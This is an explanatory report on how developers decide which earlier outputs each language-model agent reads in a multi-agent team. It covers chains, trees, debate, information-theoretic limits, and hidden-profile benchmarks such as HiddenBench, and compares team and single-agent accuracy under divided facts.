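# Deciding what each agent sees when language models work together

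## What it means to control what each agent sees

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. In a multi-agent system, several models, or several copies of one model, work on the same problem and pass text to one another. Developers build these teams for jobs too large for one model to do in one go, such as searching hundreds of web pages, and for questions where several attempts give a more reliable answer than one. Every team needs a rule for which earlier texts each model can read. The rule may be only a line or two of code, but it affects what the team can work out and how far agreement among its models can be trusted.

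An agent is one call to a language model, or a series of calls, with its own instructions and context. The context is all the text the model can read when it produces an output: the instructions, the question, any documents it has looked up, and messages from other agents. If one agent has found the answer but nobody has put it into a second agent's context, the second agent can't use it. Developers measure text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one, and they pay for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes.

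Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a team in which a lead agent reads the user's query, plans the research and starts three to five subagents at once. Each subagent searches in its own context and sends back condensed findings, without reading what the others have found. The lead agent combines the findings and starts more subagents if something is missing. Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

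When a developer doesn't specify what each agent sees, the toolkit's default applies, and defaults differ between toolkits. In Anthropic's toolkit, a subagent ordinarily starts with a fresh context, receives nothing from the conversation except a prompt from the main agent, and returns only its final message. The alternative, a "fork", copies the whole conversation so far. In OpenAI's toolkit, when one agent hands over to the next, the next agent sees the entire conversation history unless the developer adds a filter.

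Organisations also limit what agents can read to protect confidential information and enforce authorization. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) covers these limits. The rest of this report is about the quality of the agents' joint work.

### Workflows and access lists

A workflow is a sequence of steps, each of which gives one agent one subtask. The last step's output is the team's answer. For each step, an access list names the earlier outputs that go into that agent's context. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) use the term this way in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, which describes the Conductor, a model they trained to write workflows for other models. In their example, one agent devises an algorithm and a second agent turns it into Python code. The first agent's access list is empty and the second agent's is "all".

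An agent with an empty access list is isolated, so it reads no other agent's output. Under full sharing, every agent reads every earlier output. Most real designs fall between the two.

The access list covers only other agents' outputs. Every agent gets the original question, at least in the formal description in *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Gong and colleagues also point out that an agent forwards its own answer but not the material it read. A fact that passes through two agents is therefore rewritten twice, and may be lost along the way.

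A communication graph shows the same information visually, with an arrow from each writer to each agent that reads its output. The information also fits in a table, with a row for each reader, a column for each writer, and a 1 wherever the reader gets the writer's output. An agent's degree is the number of colleagues whose outputs it reads in one round, which is the sum of its row. Some papers, including *Topology Matters* (2025), swap the rows and columns.

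### Four patterns for one question

Suppose four agents must work out when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes. The right answer is 12:15, but agent 1 makes a mistake and writes 12:05.

In the simplest arrangement, all four access lists are empty, so the agents answer separately and a majority vote decides. A few lines of ordinary code count the answers and return the most common one, so agent 1's mistake doesn't change the result as long as most of the others answer correctly.

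| Reader | Writer 1 | Writer 2 | Writer 3 | Writer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a chain, each agent sees only the output of the agent before it, so the access lists for agents 1 to 4 are none, 1, 2 and 3. Agent 2 reads "12:05" and either catches the mistake or builds on it. Agents 3 and 4 never see agent 1's original output. Agent 3 sees only agent 2's response to it, and agent 4 sees only agent 3's response to that.

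| Reader | Writer 1 | Writer 2 | Writer 3 | Writer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In a tree with a final reader, agents 1, 2 and 3 don't see each other's outputs, so their lists are empty. Agent 4's list contains 1, 2 and 3, and it reads all their outputs before writing the team's answer. One of those outputs gives "12:05", and agent 4 can check the working, which is not possible with a vote.

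| Reader | Writer 1 | Writer 2 | Writer 3 | Writer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Many papers call a single-layer tree like this a star or a hub with spokes. Larger trees have more layers. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one with 15 agents: eight answered alone, four each read two of those answers, two more each read two of the resulting outputs, and the last agent read the final pair. No agent in that tree reads more than two outputs, but a first answer is rewritten twice before it reaches the last agent.

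All-to-all debate adds a second round of four steps, because the agents can't read each other's first answers until all four have been written. In the first round the lists are empty, as they are before a vote. In the second, each agent reads the other three first answers and revises its own, which is still in its context. Agent 1, which answered "12:05", now sees three answers of "12:15", and each of the others sees "12:05" once. A vote or a final reader then decides the result. The table shows which first-round answers each agent reads in the second round.

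| Reader | Writer 1 | Writer 2 | Writer 3 | Writer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### How much the team reads

Adding up the ones gives the number of outputs that agents read, which is zero before a vote, three in the chain and in the tree, and twelve in one exchange of the debate. The gap widens quickly as the team grows, because each of n agents in a debate reads n − 1 others. That makes n(n − 1) readings per exchange, roughly the square of the team's size. A chain in which each agent reads every earlier output, the sequential form of full sharing, requires half as many readings, but their number also grows roughly with the square of the team's size.

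| Pattern | 4 agents | 8 agents | 16 agents | n agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answers, majority vote | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain, reading the previous agent only | 3 | 7 | 15 | n − 1 |
| Tree with a final reader | 3 | 7 | 15 | n − 1 |
| Chain, reading every earlier agent | 6 | 28 | 120 | n(n − 1)/2 |
| All-to-all debate, one exchange | 12 | 56 | 240 | n(n − 1) |

If an answer with its working is 500 tokens long, sixteen agents in a debate read a total of 120,000 tokens of each other's text per exchange, compared with 7,500 in a tree. Each further round adds at least the same amount.

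*Exchange-of-Thought* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) made an early count of this kind. It included each agent's own previous output, so its figure is n² instead of n(n − 1) for all-to-all reading, and 2n for a ring, where each agent reads one neighbour. A related measure is density, the share of all possible links that a graph has. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024) gives the standard debate a density of 1. Six agents in a circle, each reading both neighbours, have 6 of the 15 possible links, so the density is 0.4 and the degree is 2.

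The name of a pattern is a poor guide to which agents read what. Yin and colleagues call a tree "Debate" and an all-to-all pattern "Memory", while *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) calls all-to-all reading "decentralized". In the "chain" that Huang and colleagues tested, each agent reads every earlier answer, so the last agent has the largest context. Two papers on "chains" may well have tested different rules, and you can tell only by checking the access lists.

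### Who, when and in what form

A table of zeros and ones records which agents read which others, but not when they read or exactly what they see. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies of debate and sorted these choices into topology, protocol and format.

Debate designs are fairly uniform in which agents read which others. Of the 151 designs in the 141 studies, 72.2% connect every agent to every other, and 88.7% keep the same connections throughout. Motger and colleagues attribute this more to convention than to systematic comparison.

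The designs split more evenly on timing. In 47.0% of them, the agents write at the same time from the same context and then exchange answers. In 42.4%, they take turns, so later agents read what earlier ones wrote before giving their own answers. Both arrangements can connect every agent to every other, but with the train question, taking turns means that agent 2 reads "12:05" before doing any arithmetic of its own.

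Timing also matters when agents fetch messages themselves. In the simulated workplace of *Relic* (2026), a message enters an agent's context only when the agent reads it, so an agent can have access to a message before reading it.

One agent can receive another's whole record (every search, calculation and dead end), a summary of it, or only the answer. An agent that receives only "12:05" has no working to check, while the full record shows where the minutes were miscalculated but takes longer to read. In the survey, 86.1% of designs pass messages on unaltered. Some systems pass on a model's internal numerical states instead of text, and *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys that work. Ordinary language is used in 99.3% of the debate designs, and the rest of this discussion covers only text.

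In Anthropic's team of research agents, the lead agent reads condensed findings from every subagent once the whole batch has finished. A developer could instead let it read each report as it comes in, or give it the full search records, without changing any entry in the table. These settings can be changed independently, so an experiment that changes two of them at once cannot show which one made the difference.

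### Two reasons that pull in opposite directions

The argument for showing agents more is that an agent cannot use information it does not see. Gong and colleagues give the example of a team planning a trip abroad. One agent finds a flight with a stop in a third country. Another agent, which is not shown the stop, looks up visa rules and applies those for a direct flight. The finished itinerary leaves out a transit visa, even though the first agent had found the stop that required it.

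*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of agents that share a store for notes with pairs that don't. Each agent held half of a calculation. In one run, the first had the number 861298, whose digits add up to 34, and the second had 659838, whose digits add up to 39. Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1326. No prompt mentioned that other agents were using the same store. With the shared store, both agents submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in a second version that another researcher built independently. When the researchers made the stores private and changed nothing else, both agents submitted the right answer in 0 of 50 runs in each version.

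The task makes that result almost inevitable, but the follow-up result is less obvious. Removing the clause "check your workspace again before submitting" from the prompt reduced the number of runs in which agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read another agent's entry from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. Without the clause, the agents looked at the store once, at the start, before their partner had written anything there.

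The argument for showing agents less is that an agent that has read another agent's answer no longer gives an independent one, and a majority vote can only correct errors that the voters do not share. Huang and colleagues measured how much agents tend to be right and wrong on the same questions, using 20 agents made from four small, freely downloadable models and five prompt styles. When two agents on different models answered alone, their correlation was about 0.35. All-to-all debate added 0.12 and the chain added 0.18. A hub with spokes, where every agent except the hub answers alone, added only 0.01.

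Their counts of changed answers need to be compared with a baseline, because models vary from one run to the next. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, 32% of the agents that had been right alone were wrong in the chain. In the hub arrangement, where almost no agent read anything, the figure was 23%. If we treat the hub figure as the level of chance, reading accounts for about 9 points. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the same comparison favours reading, since 55% of the agents that had been wrong alone were right in the chain, against 25% in the hub. For these models, the benefit of reading depended heavily on the kind of question, though larger models may behave differently.

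When Gong and colleagues add a connection to a workflow, the new message may give the receiving agent a missing fact, or it may carry a wrong conclusion that replaces the agent's correct answer. The agents' final answer alone does not show which happened, so the method also checks how the receiving agent's output changed before keeping or discarding the result.

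## What theory says is lost when information is withheld

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out a theory of this problem in human organisations in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). In a later dictionary entry, Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may base them on different information. Agents working on one question roughly fit that definition. *TeamGym* (2026), a set of tests in which facts are divided among AI agents, cites Marschak and Radner's book.

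### Why an ideal team never loses by sharing

Suppose a member of a team uses the best possible rule for turning the facts they see into a decision. If they receive one more message, they can ignore it and decide as before, so the best rule with the message is at least as good as the best rule without it. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* states the general principle that costless information is always weakly valuable, meaning that it may be useless but can't do harm.

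By this argument, full sharing is never worse than any other access rule, so any case for withholding must depend on an assumption that fails in practice. One assumption is that agents are ideal readers. An ideal reader changes a correct answer only when the evidence favours a change, and its answers improve on average. The agents that Huang and colleagues tested on TruthfulQA often dropped correct answers after reading wrong ones, so they did not ignore messages as easily as an ideal reader would.

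The argument also assumes that a reader knows how each message came about. If three colleagues all relied on the same mistaken web page, an ideal reader treats their agreement as one piece of evidence, but a real agent may treat it as three. The same problem arises when the colleagues are copies of one model with the same bias.

The case for sharing information also assumes that doing so has no drawbacks. But developers pay for every token an agent reads, models tend to use long contexts less well than short ones, and waiting for another agent takes time. According to *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026), Marschak and Radner themselves addressed delay by working out how much information to gather when gathering more takes longer. *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner, 1972) compared two kinds of message, prices and demands, when decisions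 are due before the exchange of messages has finished.

### One agent with everything, or several with messages

Developers often split a job among several agents when one could have done it alone. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, to analyse what such a split can lose.

The theorem needs a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of the correct answer Y, written H(Y), is zero when the answer is certain and one bit when it is an even choice between yes and no. Reading a context C usually lowers the uncertainty, and the size of the reduction is the mutual information, I(Y;C). Now suppose an agent reads C and writes a message M, using nothing but C and perhaps some randomness. The data processing inequality is

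I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M).

The message M can't carry more information about the answer than the context C it came from. Tran and Kiela also give the argument in terms of errors. An agent that holds C can write M itself and then apply any method of answering from M, with the same chance of being wrong. It may also have a better method that uses the parts of C missing from M. The lowest error rate achievable from C is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable from M.

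So an ideal agent that holds everything does at least as well as an ideal agent that reads only messages about it. This result doesn't apply when no agent could hold all of C, for example because the documents are too long for one context or the facts belong to different departments. It also doesn't apply if an agent runs a new search before writing, since M then contains something that was not in C. A final reader that gets the original material as well as the messages loses no information.

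The theorem also doesn't account for the work of drawing conclusions from information. If an agent knows a train's departure time and the length of the journey, a colleague's calculation of the arrival time adds no information in the theorem's sense, but it can still help if the agent would have got the sum wrong.

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) splits an agent's chance of a wrong decision into V(H) + e(H), where H is everything the agent has received so far. V(H) is the error rate that even a perfect reasoner would have with H, and e(H) is the extra error from using H badly. A second agent that reviews the same reports can lower e(H) but not V(H), while opening another source can lower V(H). The data processing inequality concerns V, but many of the benefits developers want from a team, such as checking and second attempts, concern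 e.

Tran and Kiela also point out that real models don't use all of their context equally well. If C̃ is the part a model effectively uses, the theorem guarantees I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M) but not I(Y;C̃) ≥ I(Y;M). If a single agent uses its context badly enough, a team that passes well-chosen messages may do better, even though the messages contain less than the full context.

### The test at equal budgets

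Teams usually generate more text than single agents, so comparing only their accuracy doesn't separate the effect of the team from the effect of extra computation. Tran and Kiela gave both the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model generates while reasoning before its final answer. They used questions from FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue, which require combining several facts about the world. They tested Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

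The sequential team came closest to matching a single agent. In this team, a planner breaks the question into steps, and each worker reads the question, the plan and the earlier steps' outputs. A last agent reads the step outputs and states the answer. In the debate, two agents answer alone and then criticise each other's answers, and a judge picks one. In the "parallel roles" team, two solvers, an agent that extracts facts and a sceptic work separately, and another agent combines their outputs. In the ensemble, several agents answer alone and a judge picks one answer. The table shows average accuracy over the four models and two sets of questions.

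| Cap on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential | Debate | Parallel roles | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 39.8% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.7% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

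At caps of 1,000 tokens or more, the single agent beat the sequential team by three to four points. The other teams closed most of the gap at the highest caps but used far more of their allowance. On MuSiQue with a cap of 10,000 tokens, the DeepSeek model working alone used 724 thinking tokens on average and got 41.7% right, while the debate team used 2,506 and got 36.0% right.

Some of the sequential team's errors seem to come from information being lost as it passed between agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 MuSiQue questions that the team got wrong. In 23 of them, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The same thing happened to the single agent in 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right.

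Teams of agents matched or beat the single agent in some conditions. Most teams were ahead at 100 tokens, though Tran and Kiela point out that so small a budget allows hardly any useful reasoning in either arrangement. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate beat the ordinary single agent on MuSiQue at every budget, for example by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. A longer prompt telling the single agent to compare interpretations of the question before answering raised its score to 45.5%. The budgets were also less equal here than they appear, because Google treats the requested number as a guide, not a strict limit. At a requested 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 390 tokens of visible reasoning alone and about 760 in the debate.

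The other exception follows from the point about badly used context. Tran and Kiela damaged Qwen3-30B's written reasoning before the model gave its answer. When they replaced 70% of the text with random tokens, the sequential team got 22.5% right and the single agent 20.0%. When they masked 70% of the words, the figures were 23.1% and 22.0%. The single agent stayed ahead at 30% damage and when they inserted up to 30 irrelevant sentences. The team therefore led only under damage much heavier than a few distracting passages. The experiment also damaged the model's own reasoning, which isn't the same as giving it a long document.

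Every worker in the sequential team could read the whole question, so Tran and Kiela's results measure the loss from splitting one line of reasoning among several agents. They don't cover teams whose members start with different facts.

### When an accurate report is worth nothing

When facts are divided among a team, no single agent holds C at the start, so the agents have to pass information to each other. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) separates three conditions for this to work. Sufficiency means the form of the message keeps the information the team needs. Selection means the sender picks the relevant evidence. Utilization means the reader correctly uses what it receives.

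One example of insufficient messages involves an order for a cable connector. One agent knows which of two types the customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. All combinations are equally likely. Each agent reports its honest estimate of the chance that the two match.

| Ordered | Delivered | First agent's report | Second agent's report | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
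| A | A | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| A | B | 50% | 50% | No |
| B | A | 50% | 50% | No |
| B | B | 50% | 50% | Yes |

Both reports are correct given what each agent knows, but they are the same in every row, so the team learns nothing from exchanging them. If the agents exchange the connector types instead, they can be certain of the answer.

Chu and Shen measure the damage as a reporting loss. They score predictions by logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to what actually happened. A confident correct prediction scores close to zero, and a confident wrong one scores very badly. Let P stand for the agents' probability reports, assumed to be perfectly accurate, and U for all the evidence behind them. The reporting loss is

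Δ = (lowest expected loss from P) − (lowest expected loss from U).

In the connector example, a reader that has only the reports can do no better than predict 50%, so its loss is −log(1/2) = log 2, or about 0.693 with natural logarithms, whatever the outcome. A reader that has the two types predicts the outcome with certainty, so its loss is −log 1 = 0. The reporting loss is the difference, log 2, or one bit. That is all the uncertainty in this yes-or-no question, so the reports kept none of the information the types gave about the outcome.

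Probability reports can also be enough. In a second task, three agents each have a private reading from an instrument that is right 70% of the time, and all of them see one shared inspection of the same machine. The errors are independent, so the reporting loss is zero. Each agent's odds include the shared inspection, so a reader can recover the exact joint probability by multiplying the three agents' odds and dividing out the two extra copies of that inspection.

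Skipping the division can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a fault and no fault are equally likely before any readings. The shared inspection, which is right 75% of the time, indicates a fault, while all three private instruments indicate that the machine is fine. Each agent's honest estimate of a fault is then 56%. Multiplying the three odds without a correction counts the inspection three times and gives 68%. An ideal reader would count it once and get 19%, the true probability on all the evidence. Chu and Shen measured the same effect across all the possible readings with this inspection, with an average loss of 0.638 without the correction and 0.398 with it.

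The paper also tested a fuller version of the connector task, with added requirements for capacity and operating temperature. Pooling the agents' probability reports gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing the underlying specifications to a final reader gave the right answer in all 60. The gap was the same for all three models, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Google's small Gemma-4-E4B. Both Qwen models reported exactly the right local probabilities, so better estimates would not have helped. Only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible, so always answering "incompatible" would do about as well as pooling the reports.

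In another experiment, Chu and Shen varied how much the reports left out. Across nine settings, Qwen3.5-27B's extra loss from pooling reports was within 0.020 of the calculated reporting loss. The smaller Qwen model's extra loss matched the calculated loss less closely because the model made mistakes in estimating probabilities and in reading the full evidence.

The choice of facts to send also matters, even when the amount of information stays the same. Ao and colleagues analyse two providers that must offer the same appointment slot. Suppose there are 100 slots, numbered 00 to 99, and each provider's agent may report only one digit. If both report the tens digit and both digits are 4, ten matching slots are still possible. A coordinator that can ask only whether a given provider has a given slot may then need ten checks. If one agent reports a tens digit of 4 and the other a units digit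 of 7, the only possible match is slot 47, and two checks are enough.

### Asking before answering

A sender that doesn't know what the receiver needs may have to send everything. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent has a manual that lists K error codes, each marked yes or no for whether the machine needs service. A second agent knows which code has come up.

If the manual holder has to write first, it needs about K bits. K yes-or-no entries can be filled in 2^K ways. A message with fewer than K bits has fewer than 2^K possible forms, so at least two different manuals must produce the same message. Those manuals differ in at least one entry, and if the question concerns that entry, the reader can't tell which answer is right.

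If the second agent asks first, it needs log₂ K bits (rounded up to a whole number) to name the code, and the reply takes one bit. The total is 7 bits instead of 64 with 64 codes, and 11 instead of 1,024 with 1,024 codes. The saving comes from adding one entry, the second agent's question, to the manual holder's access list.

Chu and Shen tested both arrangements on 100 manuals of 16 or 64 entries, with messages limited to 64 tokens in total. When the reader asked its question first, both Qwen models gave the right answer in all 100 cases. When the manual holder sent entries without seeing the question, 74 answers were right. Only seven entries fitted in that message, and they included the one needed in 29 cases, so the reader had to guess in the other 71. When the manual holder could see the question from the start, both methods scored 100.

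The advantage of asking first depends on how the sender writes the table. A more compact code, which packs several entries into each character, fits a whole 64-entry table into 64 tokens. With that code, blind sending and asking first were both right in all 50 cases tested. For small tables, a better format can therefore replace an extra exchange.

Agents don't always ask when they should. Gemma left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges, and asking first scored 35 of 50, compared with 37 for blind sending. Gemma answered correctly in all 16 exchanges where both the question and the relevant entry arrived. A tight allowance caused a similar failure in the compatibility task. When agents took turns under the 64-token limit, the first speaker had room for three relevant facts, but its instructions limited it to two. Qwen3.5-27B got 53 of 60 cases right in this discussion, and all seven errors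 came in cases where a needed fact was missing.

A model can also make mistakes when it receives all the information. A compact table of 1,024 entries fits into 256 tokens, and Chu and Shen confirmed that the complete table and the question reached Qwen3.5-27B in all 25 cases, but it answered only 22 correctly. In Ao and colleagues' terms, V was zero and all three mistakes counted towards e. The mistakes disappeared when Chu and Shen reran the 25 cases with identical prompts and raised the model's reasoning allowance from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens.

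Asking first also scored 25 of 25 on these large tables, with only 28 tokens of messages. But it took three model calls instead of one, and the agents processed about 42,600 tokens per case, compared with about 5,100 for the complete table at the smaller reasoning allowance.

### How the need to communicate grows

The teams Chu and Shen studied had two or three agents with evidence. In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens as the input and the team grow. They divide an input of length N equally among w agents and ask how much total work, time and communication a correct solution requires. Time is the number of steps in the longest chain where each step must wait for the previous one. Communication is the number of messages sent.

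The analysis covers three tasks. In recall, the agents all know the question and must find one entry in a long list, as in the lookup task. In state tracking, they follow a series of changes to the end, such as the moves in a chess game. In k-hop reasoning, they follow k links, for instance from George to his friend and then to the friend's boss. The table shows how the required resources grow, ignoring constant factors.

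| Task | Total work | Time | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | w | Constant | Constant |
| State tracking | N | N/w + log w | w |
| k-hop reasoning | w × k | k | k |

Recall is the easy case. Each agent searches its own part of the list, and the one that finds the entry sends its value to a manager. Adding agents allows a longer list without increasing the number of useful messages.

State tracking is the case in which a team saves time. The simplest example is parity, which means whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. Four agents can split the string 11100100 into the pairs 11, 10, 01 and 00. Each agent spends two steps reading its pair, and they find even, odd, odd and even counts. The first agent then sends its result to the second, which combines even and odd into odd, while the third sends its result to the fourth, which also gets odd. In the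 last round, the second agent sends "odd" to the fourth, which combines the two odd counts into an even total. The team takes four steps, two for reading and two for combining, while one agent working alone needs eight.

When w agents split N symbols evenly, each reads N/w of them. Each round of combining halves the number of results, so there are log₂ w rounds. For 1,024 symbols and 32 agents, this takes 32 + 5 = 37 steps instead of 1,024.

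No team can do much better. A single agent can imitate a whole team by writing out each member's steps in turn, so a team can't reduce the total work by more than a constant factor. Earlier research showed that one transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models), in the simplified form that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues analyse, must write a number of steps proportional to N to compute parity. A team's total work must therefore also be proportional to N. Since w agents working for D steps can do at most w × D steps of work, D must be at least proportional to N/w. The number of messages must grow in proportion to the number of agents, because changing a single digit in any agent's part changes the answer.

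This task takes far more agents when they work in isolation, even if every agent reads the whole string. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that a majority vote, in which each agent reasons for only about log N steps, needs a number of voters that grows faster than any power of N. A team that passes on partial results needs only N agents for the same reasoning time, because its agents can build on one another's work.

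These bounds assume that agents make no mistakes, but each combining step can introduce an error. If each agent call gets its small parity sum wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, a combining tree with M calls gives the wrong final answer with probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)^M)/2. Combining 64 digits two at a time takes 63 calls. With ε at 1%, the final answer is wrong 36% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Combining eight at a time takes nine calls and lowers the error rate to about 8%, provided the agents are as reliable with eight digits as with two. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tried groups of two, four and eight with Llama models and settled on four. Their combining tree beat a majority vote of eight agents on parity, and its lead grew with the length of the string.

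For k-hop reasoning, adding agents lets the system hold more facts but doesn't save time in the worst case. Suppose one agent holds the facts for every odd-numbered link and another holds the facts for every even-numbered link. Neither can look up its next link until the other has reported, so the number of messages has to grow with k, no matter how many agents there are. No method can improve on the worst-case time bound by more than a logarithmic factor.

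The method that meets the bound resembles asking first. A manager sends the current question to all the workers, the worker that has the fact replies, and the manager uses the reply to write the next question. If an access rule let the workers see only the original question, they could not look up the second link, because they would not know whose boss to look for.

In their experiments, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave each worker 20 facts out of a total of 100, 200 or 500, and compared this question-and-answer team with a majority vote among eight agents that each read all the facts. The team was generally more accurate, and its advantage grew with the number of links, which ranged from 4 to 20. The vote was sometimes more accurate when there were only four links. The researchers suggest that on such short chains the risk of a mistake in each round of messages outweighed the difficulty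 of searching a longer list.

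## When the facts are divided: how much teams lose

Two trial runs show whether a team has to exchange facts. In the first, each agent answers alone, using only the material it will start with. In the second, one agent answers with everybody's material in its context. If the agents mostly fail alone and the agent with all the material mostly succeeds, the facts are divided. If one agent succeeds alone, the team doesn't need messages to supply missing facts. If the agent with all the material fails too, a fact may be missing from the material, or the task may be too hard for the model. When the combined material is too long for one context, the second run has to use a smaller version of the task.

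The second run's accuracy is also the target for the team. The gap between that accuracy and the team's shows how much is lost by dividing the facts. In most of the tests below the loss is large, even though the agents could send each other anything.

### When the shared facts point the wrong way

In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a controlled form of this situation, called a hidden profile, in experiments on human groups. All members know the same facts favouring a wrong option, and each also holds facts that nobody else has. The right option becomes clear only when the group combines these private facts. The members don't know which of their facts are private.

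*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) gives an example in which four agents must choose where to evacuate. All four know the same facts about three places. A bridge leads to West City, which has hotels with supplies. A tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers. A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, which has only a school without privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the trails. On these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't.

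| Agent | Private fact | What two facts show together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge | The bridge to West City is about to flood |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute | The bridge to West City is about to flood |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel | The tunnel to East Town is probably blocked |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck | The tunnel to East Town is probably blocked |

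That leaves the driveway to North Hill. No private fact rules out a destination by itself, so agent 1 has little reason to bring up the river while the others compare hotels and volunteers. Full sharing doesn't solve this, because agent 1 may never mention the river.

### How much discussion recovers

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles. They wrote three tasks, adapted five from experiments on people and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own share. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta each ran every task ten times.

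Before discussion, the models' accuracy ranged from 8.2% to 21.7%. After discussion it averaged 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for one agent with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest after discussion, at 67.1%, but that was 31 points below its score with all the facts. GPT-5-Nano's accuracy did not improve with discussion. Stronger models have appeared since, so the loss may now be smaller.

People also lose accuracy when the facts are divided. On the three tasks that Li and colleagues wrote, human groups were right 12.5% of the time before discussion, 38.5% after it and 60.4% when given all the facts. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3%.

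Longer discussions didn't reliably help GPT-4.1 on these three tasks. Its accuracy was 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after fifteen and 13.3% after twenty. Telling the agents that others might hold different information raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. In a separate test of group size, discussion added 35 points with three agents and less than one point with seven. However, most group sizes were tested on only five to seven tasks, and groups of six gained more than groups of five.

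In the most informative test, which used 18 tasks, code added all of each agent's facts to its first message, so the agents didn't decide what to share. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. Both models could combine the facts easily once they had them. A "secretary" agent that summarised each round raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to only 24.1%, since a summary can't include facts the agents haven't disclosed.

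A milder rule worked nearly as well. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty. GPT-4.1 reached 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.7%. The agents read messages from the same agents as before, so the improvement came from what they wrote.

Discussion can also improve an answer for reasons other than supplying missing facts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* with a planning task in which a leader and two workers allocate jobs. Each agent sees its own resources and part of the shared ones. A plan's score is its value as a percentage of the best possible plan's value, or zero if the team lacks the resources for it. The table compares a single agent that answers once, a team with the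 facts divided among its agents, and a team in which every agent starts with all the facts.

| Model | One agent, all facts | Team, divided facts | Team, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 91.7 | 80.3 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 53.5 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 58.5 | 60.1 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40.5 | 49.7 | 55.0 |

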